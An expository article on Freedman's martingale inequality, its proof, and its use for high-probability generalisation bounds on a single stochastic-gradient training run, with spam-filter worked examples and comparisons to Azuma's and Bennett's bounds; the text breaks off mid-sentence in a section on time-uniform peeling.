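# Freedman's inequality and generalisation bounds for a single training run

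## A training run as a sequence of dependent steps

Freedman's inequality, published by David Freedman in 1975, limits how far a sum of random terms can drift from zero when the terms depend on one another but each has mean zero given everything that came before it. For independent terms it reduces to Bernstein's inequality, an older bound based on their variance, as *Adaptivity of averaged stochastic gradient descent to local strong convexity* (2013) points out. Machine learning theorists use Freedman's inequality because training updates the model after each batch of data, so the model used on each new batch depends on the earlier ones. The inequality lets them use a single run to prove a bound, with a stated probability of error, on how well the models from that run do on new data.

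### Risk and the generalisation gap

Here $z$ denotes a data point (such as an email labelled "spam" or "not spam"), $w$ the parameters of a model, and $\ell(w,z)$ the loss, which is larger when the model does worse on $z$. Losses lie between 0 and $\Delta$. For example, if the loss is 1 for a misclassified email and 0 otherwise, then $\Delta = 1$.

The population risk $R(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(w,z)$ is the expected loss on a fresh draw from the data distribution. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. The empirical risk is the average loss on the $n$ examples in hand,

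$$\hat R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,z_i),$$

and the generalisation gap is the difference $R(w) - \hat R(w)$. A small gap does not make a good model, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, take care to say. A spam filter that tosses a coin has a population risk of 1/2 and an empirical risk close to 1/2. Its gap is tiny and it is useless. What a small gap does mean is that the number measured on the training data is a good estimate of the number one cares about.

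The classical theory also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider this assumption safe for handwritten digits collected from many different writers, but not for drug discovery, where the labelled compounds are the few that chemists had already selected for expensive tests.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic algorithm behind the training of neural networks, starts from some parameters $w_0$ and repeats a single step. At step $t$ it takes a batch $B_t$, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

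$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \hat R_{B_t}(w_{t-1}),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. So $w_1$ depends on the first batch, $w_2$ on the first two, and $w_T$ on everything.

The expected gradient at each step depends on where the batches come from. Kakade compares two cases in *SGD and Generalization*. In the first, the algorithm samples from a fixed training set and may reuse examples, so the expected gradient, given the history, is the gradient of the empirical risk. In the second, every update uses a fresh example, so the expected gradient is that of the population risk. The run then takes noisy descent steps on the population risk, even though nobody can compute it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that this kind of run can find a low-risk model without anyone evaluating the empirical risk.

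For convex losses, Kakade proves a result about the second version. If no gradient is longer than $G$ and the run starts within distance $r$ of the best parameters, then after $T$ steps the average of the parameter vectors has an expected risk at most $rG/\sqrt{T}$ above the best. This expectation is an average over all the training runs that might have happened, so an expected excess risk of 0.01 is compatible with an excess of 1 in one run out of a hundred. Someone who has trained one model wants a bound on the excess risk of that run that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$.

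### Why the ordinary argument fails on the training data

For a model that someone fixes before drawing the data, such a statement is easy. The losses $\ell(w,z_1),\dots,\ell(w,z_n)$ are independent, they lie in an interval of length $\Delta$, and their mean is $R(w)$. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of independent bounded variables, then gives

$$\Pr\big[R(w) - \hat R(w) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2}.$$

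With 10,000 examples, $\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the gap is below 0.015. This bound doesn't depend on the model's size or on how the model was produced, as long as it was produced without these 10,000 examples. The same calculation therefore works for a trained model on a validation set, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes.

Hoeffding's inequality can fail when it is applied to a trained model and its own training set. For example, an algorithm could store the training emails with their labels, answer correctly on those, and give the wrong answer on every other email. Its empirical risk is 0 whatever the training set, but if emails rarely repeat, its population risk is close to 1. The inequality still holds for every look-up table the algorithm could have produced, provided the table is chosen before the emails are drawn.

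The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains the failure in terms of bad datasets, which for a given model are those on which the empirical risk is far too low. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of drawing a bad dataset to at most $\delta$, but it does not identify which datasets are bad. The training set may be a bad dataset for the very model trained on it, and with the memorising algorithm it always is. The thesis also argues that fixing the trained model fixes the training set, which leaves no randomness for the inequality to apply to.

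### One batch, step by step

The problem disappears if each model is tested only on data that was not used to train it. A one-pass run provides such a test at every step. Suppose a spam filter trains on batches of ten fresh emails. After four batches its parameters are $w_4$, and it misclassifies 30% of all email, though no engineer could observe this figure. Batch 5 then tests $w_4$ on ten emails that were not used to train it.

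The filtration $\mathcal F_0, \mathcal F_1, \mathcal F_2, \dots$ is the growing record of everything determined by the end of each step. Here $\mathcal F_4$ contains the starting point, the first four batches and any random choices the algorithm has made. A quantity is predictable if the record before the current step determines it. At step 5, the number of errors on batch 5 is not predictable, but the parameters $w_4$ are, and so is their population risk of 0.30, even though nobody knows that value.

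Call the loss of the current model on the new batch, before the update, the pre-update loss $\hat\ell_t$. The difference

$$D_t = R(w_{t-1}) - \hat\ell_t$$

is a martingale difference, meaning a random term whose expected value, given everything known before it, is zero. If the filter gets two of the ten emails wrong, $D_5 = 0.30 - 0.20 = 0.10$. Five errors make it $-0.20$. Given $\mathcal F_4$ the expected number of errors is three, so the positive and negative values balance. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) carries out this argument in general, and it needs very little: the past must determine $w_{t-1}$, and the new batch must be independent of the past. Convexity does not come into it, and neither does the number of parameters.

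The terms $D_1, D_2, \dots$ are still not independent. For a filter with error rate $r$, the variance of $D_t$ given the past is $r(1-r)/10$, which is 0.021 at an error rate of 30% and 0.009 at 10%. How quickly the error rate falls depends on which emails came early, so the early draws affect the spread of the later terms. *Online Learning* gives an example with the same structure, in which a gambler bets on a fair coin and chooses each stake based on earlier wins and losses. The size of the next gain or loss depends on the history, but its expected value remains zero.

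The argument requires the loss on batch 5 to be measured at $w_4$, before the update. It fails for the updated parameters $w_5$, because the step that produced them was designed to lower the loss on these same ten emails. For a small step size, that step lowers the batch loss by roughly $\eta_5$ times the squared length of the gradient. The argument fails for the same reason, on a larger scale, when a run makes repeated passes over its data.

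### Following the path or covering the class

Add up the martingale differences over a run of $T$ steps and divide by $T$:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T R(w_{t-1}) \;=\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \hat\ell_t \;+\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T D_t .$$

The left side is the average population risk of the models that the run visited. The first term on the right is in the training log, and Freedman's inequality, or a cruder relative of it, bounds the second. Following the path means taking the models as training produces them and judging each on data it has not seen. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) does this for one-pass SGD and shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the summed population risks are at most twice the summed pre-update losses, plus a term proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$. The argument does not use the number of models that training might have produced, so the bound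 does not get looser merely because the model has more parameters. The drawbacks are that the data must be fresh at every step and that the guarantee covers an average over the visited models, while people often want to use the last one.

The other way is to cover the class. Fix a model in advance, run it unchanged along the data, and bound its gap as before. Then do this for every model that training could conceivably output, and ask for all the bounds to hold at once. The tool for this is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. For $N$ models,

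$$\Pr\big[\text{some } w_j \text{ has } R(w_j)-\hat R(w_j) \ge \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^N \Pr\big[R(w_j)-\hat R(w_j) \ge \varepsilon\big] \;\le\; N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2},$$

$$\text{and setting the right-hand side to } \delta \text{ gives } \quad \varepsilon = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The fraction $(\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/n$ is the complexity per sample, $C$, so the bound is $\Delta\sqrt{C/2}$. The bound holds for all $N$ models simultaneously, so it holds for whichever one the training run produces, regardless of how the run arrives at it or how many passes it makes over the data. It also holds for the memorising algorithm, but it is worthless there because $N$, the number of possible look-up tables, is so large.

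The bound grows slowly with the number of models because it depends on that number's logarithm. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ again, going from one model to a million only raises the bound from 0.015 to 0.030. But even a neural network with a million one-bit parameters can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms. The formula then gives a bound of 5.9 on the gap, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To get a bound below 0.1 with this much data, the model would have to be describable in at most about 280 bits.

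Some of the loss comes from the union bound, which adds up probabilities as though no two of the events could happen together. If 1,000 filters classify the same ten emails by independent coin tosses, each has a probability of 1/1024 of a perfect score. The union bound on the probability that at least one is perfect is about 0.98, but the true probability is about 0.62. The overcount can be far larger when many models are near-copies of each other. Covering nets reduce it by letting one model stand in for all its neighbours.

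A more basic complaint is that the method gives an upper bound that holds for every model, when only the model that training returns needs one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls this "potentially wasteful". One way to reduce the waste is to favour some models over others. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use a version in which each model $h$ gets a prior weight $P(h)$, chosen before seeing the data, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln N$. Models with a short description get a large weight and a tight bound, which leaves the other models with looser bounds.

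### Two meanings of "single trajectory"

Papers on this subject often use the phrase "learning from a single trajectory", but in different senses. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) use "trajectory" for the path of the weights, which is the small set of parameter vectors that the optimiser visits out of all those it might have visited. The data in their setting are independent draws.

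In *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory* (Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco, 2026), the trajectory is the stream of data, one finite record of a system in which each state leads randomly to the next. Dependence between examples in this stream reduces the information they provide. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) gives the usual rule of thumb that $N$ correlated examples provide about as much information as $N/\tau$ independent ones, where $\tau$ is the time it takes for the process's dependence on its past to fade. A million sensor readings with $\tau = 100$ are therefore equivalent to about 10,000 independent readings. If the dependence never fades, learning from one stream is in general impossible. Kachaiev and colleagues therefore assume that the system settles at a steady rate into a long-run distribution, and they define population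 risk with respect to that distribution.

Text is also a dependent sequence, and bounds for language models avoid the assumption about forgetting by bounding a different quantity. Finzi and colleagues fix a model $h$, run it along the tokens (the word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time), and compare its loss on each token with its expected loss if only that token were redrawn after the same context. Each difference has mean zero given the preceding text, however far back the dependence reaches, so a Freedman-type inequality applies, and a union bound extends the result to every model in the class. The result bounds the token-wise risk, which is the expected loss when each next token is redrawn while the training contexts stay fixed. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), which introduced bounds of this type, states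 that they do not extend to contexts absent from the training data. One pass over independently drawn documents, with the weights followed from batch to batch, gives a bound that covers new documents and their new contexts, but only for the average of the models along the way.

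## Freedman's inequality and its proof

In a one-pass run, the average population risk of the visited models equals the average pre-update loss plus the average of the martingale differences $D_t$. Freedman's inequality limits how large that last average can be. Write

$$S_n = D_1 + \dots + D_n, \qquad V_n = \sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[D_t^2 \mid \mathcal F_{t-1}\big].$$

$V_n$ is the predictable quadratic variation, the sum of the conditional variances up to step $n$. Suppose that no $D_t$ can exceed a number $b$, the increment bound. Then for all positive $x$ and $v$,

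$$\Pr\big[\text{for some } n:\; S_n \ge x \text{ and } V_n \le v\big] \;\le\; \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\,(v + bx/3)}\right).$$

*Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales* (Tropp, 2011) gives the inequality in this form. It needs only an upper limit on $D_t$, which can be arbitrarily negative. Bounding $|S_n|$ also requires $-D_t \le b$, and applying the inequality to both $S_n$ and $-S_n$ doubles the right-hand side. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the inequality as measuring time by accumulated conditional variance instead of by the number of observations.

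Later authors disagree about what Freedman printed in *On tail probabilities for martingales* (1975). Tropp credits the version with $bx/3$ to Theorem 1.6 of that paper, and Dzhaparidze and van Zanten (2001), in *On Bernstein-type inequalities for martingales*, also attribute it to Freedman. But Howard and colleagues quote the same theorem with a sharper but less readable right-hand side, which appears below as Bennett's form. Fan, Grama and Liu (2015), in *Exponential inequalities for martingales with applications*, quote a weaker bound, with $bx$ in place of $bx/3$. All three versions follow from the same proof, so crediting Freedman with the $bx/3$ version is fair in substance, although the factor of 1/3 seems to be a later simplification.

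### Why the condition on the variance matters

The inequality bounds the probability that the sum reaches $x$ while the accumulated variance is still at most $v$. It bounds $\Pr[S_n \ge x]$ itself only if $V_n$ cannot exceed $v$.

For example, suppose a fair coin toss sets the step size for a run of 10,000 steps. Each step is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability after heads, and $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability after tails. All the steps have mean zero given the past, and $b = 1$ works in both cases. The accumulated variance is 10,000 after heads and 100 after tails. With $x = 100$ and $v = 100$, which is the correct variance only after tails, the formula gives about $5 \times 10^{-17}$. But after heads the sum has a standard deviation of 100, so it ends at 100 or more about 16% of the time, and the overall probability is about 8%.

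Using the average variance doesn't give a valid bound. Here the average is 5,050, and with $x = 300$ the formula gives $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The true probability is about $7 \times 10^{-4}$, more than four times as large.

There are two valid ways to remove the condition. One is to find a $v$ that $V_n$ can never exceed, as *The spectral gap of dense random regular graphs* (2016) assumes in its version of the theorem. For the spam filter of the previous section, with batches of ten emails, the conditional variance at error rate $r$ is $r(1-r)/10$, which is at most 1/40, so $V_n \le n/40$ however training goes. The other way is to add to the bound the probability that the accumulated variance exceeds $v$, as Dzhaparidze and van Zanten show. In the coin example that probability is 1/2, so the corrected bound is true but nearly useless. Choosing $v$ well when the variance is random or unknown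 takes further work.

### The proof

Dividing every $D_t$ by $b$ reduces the problem to the case $b = 1$, so we assume $D_t \le 1$ from here on. We study $e^{\lambda S_n}$ for some $\lambda > 0$ instead of $S_n$. This exponential is very large when $S_n$ is large, and it is the product of the factors $e^{\lambda D_t}$, so we can handle it one step at a time.

**Bounding one step.** The function $(e^y - 1 - y)/y^2$ increases with $y$. Since $\lambda D_t \le \lambda$, its value at $\lambda D_t$ is at most its value at $\lambda$, and rearranging gives

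$$e^{\lambda D_t} \le 1 + \lambda D_t + \varphi(\lambda) D_t^2, \qquad \varphi(\lambda) = e^\lambda - 1 - \lambda.$$

Now take the expected value given $\mathcal F_{t-1}$. The middle term vanishes because $D_t$ has conditional mean zero. Writing $\sigma_t^2$ for the conditional variance, and using $1 + y \le e^y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda D_t} \mid \mathcal F_{t-1}\big] \le 1 + \varphi(\lambda)\sigma_t^2 \le e^{\varphi(\lambda)\sigma_t^2}.$$

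This is the only place where the proof uses the increment bound, and the bound has to hold with certainty. If the increments are unbounded, conditioning on the event that none of them is large may destroy the martingale property, as Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026) warn in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*. The event involves the whole run, so conditioning on it can shift the means of the individual steps.

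**Building a supermartingale.** Define

$$M_n = \exp\big(\lambda S_n - \varphi(\lambda) V_n\big), \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

$M_n$ equals $M_{n-1}$ times $\exp(\lambda D_n - \varphi(\lambda)\sigma_n^2)$. The record before step $n$ determines $\sigma_n^2$, so the factor $e^{-\varphi(\lambda)\sigma_n^2}$ comes out of the conditional expectation and cancels the bound just derived. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[M_n \mid \mathcal F_{n-1}] \le M_{n-1}$, which makes $M_n$ a supermartingale. It is like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that is never in their favour.

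**Stopping on the variance.** $V_n$ never decreases, and its next value is predictable. The gambler can therefore leave the table just before $V_n$ would exceed $v$, without looking into the future. The fortune then stays constant, so the stopped process is still a supermartingale. While the game lasts, $V_n \le v$. If $S_n$ reaches $x$ during that time, then

$$M_n \ge e^{\lambda x - \varphi(\lambda)v}.$$

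The event in Freedman's inequality has become an event about one gambler's fortune reaching one fixed level.

**Ville's inequality.** A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$. Ville published this in 1939. Howard and colleagues note that people commonly attribute it to Doob, although Doob acknowledged Ville's priority.

The argument is short, and Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, write it out together with Freedman's own proof. Let the gambler quit on first reaching $c$, and let $p$ be the probability that this ever happens. The expected final fortune is at least $cp$, since the fortune is never negative. It is also at most 1, since the game is never favourable. So $p \le 1/c$, and with $c = e^{\lambda x - \varphi(\lambda)v}$,

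$$\Pr\big[\text{for some } n:\; S_n \ge x \text{ and } V_n \le v\big] \le e^{\varphi(\lambda)v - \lambda x}.$$

**Choosing $\lambda$.** The last inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$ fixed in advance. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $(e^\lambda - 1)v = x$, so the best choice is $\lambda = \log(1 + x/v)$. Substituting it gives

$$\Pr\big[\text{for some } n:\; S_n \ge x \text{ and } V_n \le v\big] \le \left(\frac{v}{x+v}\right)^{x+v} e^x .$$

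Bennett obtained this right-hand side in 1962 for sums of independent terms. The best $\lambda$ depends on $v$, so $v$ must be fixed before the run and cannot be the $V_n$ that the run produces.

**Simplifying Bennett's form.** Expand $\varphi(\lambda) = \lambda^2/2! + \lambda^3/3! + \lambda^4/4! + \dots$ and replace each $k!$ by the smaller number $2 \cdot 3^{k-2}$. For $\lambda < 3$ the result is a geometric series, and

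$$\varphi(\lambda) \le \frac{\lambda^2}{2(1 - \lambda/3)}.$$

Substituting $\lambda = x/(v + x/3)$ makes the exponent $\varphi(\lambda)v - \lambda x$ at most $-x^2/(2(v + x/3))$, where the 1/3 is the ratio of $2!$ to $3!$. This gives the inequality stated at the start for $b = 1$. The general case follows by replacing $x$ with $x/b$ and $v$ with $v/b^2$, which turns $x/3$ into $bx/3$.

### The maximum over time comes free

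Ville's inequality bounds the probability that $M_n$ ever reaches $c$ by $1/c$. Markov's inequality would give the same bound only for a single step chosen in advance. Ville's inequality covers every step because $M_n$ still has expected value at most 1 if we stop it when it first reaches $c$. Freedman's inequality therefore applies to the largest value that $S_n$ takes while $V_n \le v$.

Some papers add a union bound over the time steps even though Freedman's inequality already holds for all of them at once. *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality*, a blog post that works through the 1975 argument, points to examples in papers on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. For 10,000 steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the unnecessary union bound replaces $\log(1/\delta) = 4.6$ with $\log(T/\delta) = 13.8$, which increases the main term of the resulting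 bound by about 73%.

### Two terms, and a comparison with Azuma

To use the inequality one usually fixes the failure probability $\delta$ and asks how large $S_n$ can get. Fan, Grama and Liu (2011), in *Hoeffding's inequality for supermartingales*, give the answer in a convenient form, which they derive from a bound lying between Bennett's form and the $b/3$ form. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $n$ with $V_n \le v$ satisfies

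$$S_n < \sqrt{2v\log(1/\delta)} + \frac{b}{3}\log(1/\delta).$$

The variance appears only in the square-root term, and $b$ only in the linear term. If the conditional variance is $\sigma^2$ at each of $T$ steps, then $v = T\sigma^2$. Dividing by $T$ turns the terms into $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/T}$ and $b\log(1/\delta)/(3T)$, so the linear term shrinks much faster as $T$ grows. The two terms are equal when the total variance $v$ is $b^2\log(1/\delta)/18$, which is only about 0.26 for $\delta = 0.01$ and $b = 1$.

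Azuma's inequality, from 1967, does without the variance. It assumes $|D_t| \le b$ and gives

$$\Pr\Big[\max_{n \le T} S_n \ge x\Big] \le \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2Tb^2}\right), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{n\le T} S_n < b\sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The proof is the same except for the bound on one step, which becomes $e^{\lambda^2b^2/2}$. This amounts to treating every step as a fair toss between $+b$ and $-b$, the noisiest step that the increment bound allows.

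Suppose a spam filter gets one fresh email per step for 10,000 steps and its error rate stays close to 1% throughout, although a real run would start much worse. The conditional variance is then about 0.01 per step, so we set $v = 100$, with $b = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

- Azuma: $\sqrt{2 \times 10{,}000 \times 4.6} \approx 303$, so the mean of the $D_t$ is below about 0.030.
- Freedman: $\sqrt{2 \times 100 \times 4.6} + 4.6/3 \approx 30.3 + 1.5$, so the mean is below about 0.0032.

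If the filter misclassified 1% of the emails as they arrived, Azuma's inequality only shows that its average risk is below 4%, while Freedman's shows that it is below about 1.3%. The run would need about 900,000 steps for Azuma's inequality to give a bound within 0.32 percentage points of the observed error rate, as Freedman's does.

The comparison makes Azuma's inequality look a little worse than it is, because a version due to van de Geer, quoted in the 2015 paper by Fan and colleagues, gives a tighter bound. It uses the length of the interval that contains $D_t$, and the interval can depend on the past. For a filter with error rate $r$, $D_t$ lies between $r - 1$ and $r$, an interval of length 1, which halves the figure to 0.015. This is the same figure that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a fixed model tested on 10,000 examples, and it is still almost five times Freedman's.

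Freedman's inequality does not improve on Azuma's when the steps are as noisy as $b$ allows. For fair tosses between $+1$ and $-1$, $v = 10{,}000$ and Freedman's bound is about 305, compared with 303 for Azuma's. The linear term makes Freedman's bound slightly larger here, but it can be much smaller than Azuma's when the steps are less noisy. Zhang and colleagues describe online optimisation problems, such as rebalancing a portfolio, in which the gradients are large but the noise in them is small. If $G$ bounds the gradients and $\sigma$ is the noise level, Azuma's bound on the random part of the error is too large by a factor of $G/\sigma$.

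Asymmetric bounds on the steps allow a similar gain even when the variance is not separately known. If $D_t$ has mean zero and lies between $-a$ and 1, its variance is at most $a$. Fan and colleagues (2011) use this to improve on the interval version of Azuma's inequality for all $x$ below $\tfrac34 T(1-a)^2$. This range is wide when $a$ is small and disappears when $a = 1$.

### Is the linear term real?

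The central limit theorem explains the square-root term, because a sum of many small steps with total variance $v$ behaves roughly like a normal variable, whose tail is close to $e^{-x^2/(2v)}$. The linear term could be an artefact of the proof. If it were, $e^{-x^2/(2v)}$ would be a valid bound without it.

Rare large increments settle this. Suppose that each of 10,000 steps is $+1$ with probability of about 1/10,000 and about $-1/10{,}000$ otherwise. The total variance is 1. The sum $S_T$ is almost exactly the number of upward jumps minus one, and the number of jumps is close to a Poisson variable with mean 1, the standard model for counts of rare events. The true probabilities are therefore easy to compute and to set beside the formulas with $v = b = 1$:

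| $x$ | True $\Pr[S_T \ge x]$ | Bennett's form | $b/3$ form | $e^{-x^2/(2v)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.0037 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.00034 |
| 8 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$ |

The formula must include the linear term or one like it. Without it, the formula is false from $x = 4$ onwards, and at $x = 8$ it is too small by a factor of about 90 million.

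The probability of $k$ jumps falls roughly like $1/k!$, whose logarithm is about $-k\log k$. The deviation that occurs with probability $\delta$ therefore grows like $\log(1/\delta)/\log\log(1/\delta)$, which is slightly slower than linear in $\log(1/\delta)$ but faster than its square root. The simplification to $b/3$ drops the extra logarithm in Bennett's form, which accounts for most of the gap between the two middle columns at $x = 8$. This loss rarely matters for the failure probabilities that people use in machine learning, such as 0.01.

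Bennett's form does so well here because the proof in effect compares every martingale with a Poisson variable. The quantity $e^{\varphi(\lambda)v}$ in the proof is exactly the expected value of $e^{\lambda Y}$ when $Y$ is a Poisson variable of variance $v$ with its mean subtracted. In their 2011 paper, Fan and colleagues prove a sharper inequality that also uses the number of steps. They show that it rises to Bennett's form in the Poisson case, where the number of steps grows with $v$ fixed, so knowing the number of steps gives no advantage in that limit.

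The opposite case is a martingale that moves continuously, without jumps. *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (2024) states Freedman's inequality for such martingales with the bound $e^{-x^2/(2v)}$, which lacks the linear term that accounts for jumps. Dzhaparidze and van Zanten prove that a sequence of martingales approaches this bound, with an extra factor of 2 to cover both directions, if its jumps vanish in a suitable sense.

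For a training run, the direction of the jumps matters too. Since losses are never negative, $D_t = R(w_{t-1}) - \hat\ell_t$ cannot exceed the current risk. An accurate filter that processes one email at a time has rare large jumps, but they are all downward. They occur when the filter makes a mistake, and they make the log overstate the risk. Upward jumps are more dangerous because they make the log understate the risk, but for this filter they are always small. However, the risk is not known in advance, so a direct application of the inequality sets $b$ to the full loss range $\Delta$. This loosens the bound to allow for upward jumps that an accurate model could not produce.

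### What the exponential method loses

Even Bennett's form is about seven times the true probability at $x = 8$. It is loose because the proof replaces an indicator, which is 1 if $S_n \ge x$ and 0 otherwise, with $e^{\lambda(S_n - x)}$, which can be much larger than 1 when $S_n$ exceeds $x$ and is still positive when $S_n$ is below $x$.

Kuchibhotla (2024), in *On the Missing Factor in Some Concentration Inequalities for Martingales*, describes a remedy that Bentkus and Pinelis developed. It replaces the exponential with a truncated power, such as the function equal to $(1 + \lambda u/2)^2$ where the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere. This function lies closer to the indicator. For independent terms with given variances and upper limits, the worst case is then nearly a sum of two-point variables that are usually slightly negative and occasionally jump to the limit, like the steps in the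 Poisson example. The improved bound is within a factor of $e^2/2 \approx 3.7$ of the tail of that sum, at the values the sum can take. Kuchibhotla extends the method to martingales without assuming a fixed limit on each conditional variance. However, the power of a sum doesn't split into a product, so the step-by-step argument above no longer works.

In the spam example the possible gain is modest, because knowing the variance already removes most of the looseness in the bound. If the error rate were constant at 1%, the maximum of $S_n$ over the run would exceed about 26 with probability 0.01, by the normal approximation. Freedman's inequality gives a threshold of 32 for the same probability.

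Freedman's bound is looser in simulations with less careful inputs. Cosner and colleagues use the inequality to bound the probability that a controlled system, such as a walking robot, leaves its safe region. In one test they simulated a simple system for up to 400 steps, with disturbances drawn from three distributions, each limited to values between $-1$ and 1 and a variance of at most 1/3. The bound held each time and was conservative compared with the simulated frequencies, but it was still far more informative than the guarantee that assumes the worst disturbance at every step.

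### Matrices and vectors

Training also produces random matrices and vectors, such as the noise in a gradient. Tropp proves a version of Freedman's inequality for symmetric $d \times d$ matrices. The largest eigenvalue of the sum replaces $S_n$, the norm of the summed conditional second moments replaces $V_n$, and the largest eigenvalue of each increment must be at most $b$. The right-hand side is multiplied by $d$.

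One step of the scalar proof fails for matrices, because $e^{A+B}$ is generally not equal to $e^Ae^B$ when $A$ and $B$ do not commute. Tropp handles this step with a 1973 theorem of Lieb on the concavity of a certain matrix function. The factor $d$ adds $\log d$ to $\log(1/\delta)$, which raises that term from 4.6 to 11.5 when $d = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

For vectors one can avoid the dimension altogether. *Adaptivity of averaged stochastic gradient descent to local strong convexity* uses an inequality of Pinelis for vectors in a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. If every gradient has length at most $G$, the noise vectors have length at most $2G$, and the average $\bar\xi_n$ of $n$ of them satisfies

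$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar\xi_n\|^{2p}\Big)^{1/2p} \le \sqrt{2p}\,\frac{2G}{\sqrt n} + 2p\,\frac{2G}{n}.$$

Choosing $p$ proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$ and applying Markov's inequality turns this into a high-probability bound. Like Freedman's inequality, the bound has one term that grows with the square root of $\log(1/\delta)$ and one that grows linearly in $\log(1/\delta)$. It does not depend on the number of parameters.

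## When the variance is random or unknown

In the coin-toss example above, no single variance level $v$ suited both outcomes, because $V_n$ ended at 10,000 after heads and at 100 after tails. The solution is to apply the inequality twice, once with $v = 10{,}000$ and once with $v = 100$, allowing each application a failure probability of 0.005. With probability at least 0.99 neither fails, so the sum stays below 327 if the coin shows heads and below 34 if it shows tails.

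In a training run, $V_n$ can take a range of values, and we cannot compute it even after the run ends, because the conditional variance of a loss depends on the unknown data distribution. Peeling handles the range of values. To get a bound we can compute, we must replace $V_n$ with something observable, such as the squared errors of a forecast.

### Peeling

Suppose that $|D_t| \le b$ and that $V_n$ can never exceed some number $\psi^2$. Peeling splits the possible values of $V_n$ into $m$ bands. The top band runs from $\psi^2/2$ to $\psi^2$, the next from $\psi^2/4$ to $\psi^2/2$, and so on, and the lowest band takes in everything from 0 to $\psi^2/2^{m-1}$. In each band, apply Freedman's inequality with $v$ equal to the band's upper end and failure probability $\delta/m$. By the union bound, all $m$ statements hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, and whatever value $V_n$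 takes, one of them covers it. Except in the lowest band, the upper end is at most $2V_n$, so one can write the result in terms of $V_n$ itself:

$$|S_n| \le \sqrt{8\max\left\{V_n, \frac{\psi^2}{2^m}\right\}\log\frac{2m}{\delta}} + \frac43\, b\log\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) uses this form to analyse an algorithm that learns the long-run reward of each action from observed transitions. The noise in each update depends on the algorithm's current estimates, so the accumulated variance is also random.

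In the spam filter example, with a 1% error rate and 10,000 single-email steps, $V_n$ is about 100. The conditional variance of a zero-or-one loss is at most 1/4, so $\psi^2 = 2{,}500$ is always a valid upper bound on $V_n$. With $m = 14$ bands, the floor $\psi^2/2^m$ is about 0.15, which is too small to matter. For $\delta = 0.01$, the bound would use $\log(2/\delta) = 5.3$ if $V_n$ were known in advance, while peeling requires $\log(2m/\delta) = 7.9$. This raises the main term by about 22%. Doubling the number of bands would add another 4%.

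The constants loosen the bound more than the logarithm does. The peeled form has an 8 under the square root where Freedman's inequality with known variance has a 2, which doubles the main term. One factor of $\sqrt2$ arises because the ends of each band differ by a factor of 2. The other comes from a simplification in the proof that a more careful calculation would avoid. The peeled form bounds the absolute value of the mean of the $D_t$ by 0.0090. The known variance would give 0.0034, and the safe choice $v = 2{,}500$ would give 0.0165.

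The peeled bound is mainly useful in proofs because it still contains $V_n$, which depends on the filter's unobserved error rate. In a proof, one can often bound $V_n$ by other quantities, sometimes including the martingale itself.

### Sloping lines and bounds for all times

Peeling as described needs the ceiling $\psi^2$. To do without it, use infinitely many bands and give each a smaller share of the failure probability than the one below it. *False discovery proportion envelopes with m-consistency* (2023), a paper on multiple testing, does this with doubling bands that start at $b^2$ and shares $\delta/j^2$ for $j = 1, 2, \dots$ Writing $\tilde V_n$ for the larger of $V_n$ and $b^2$, it obtains for all $n$ at once

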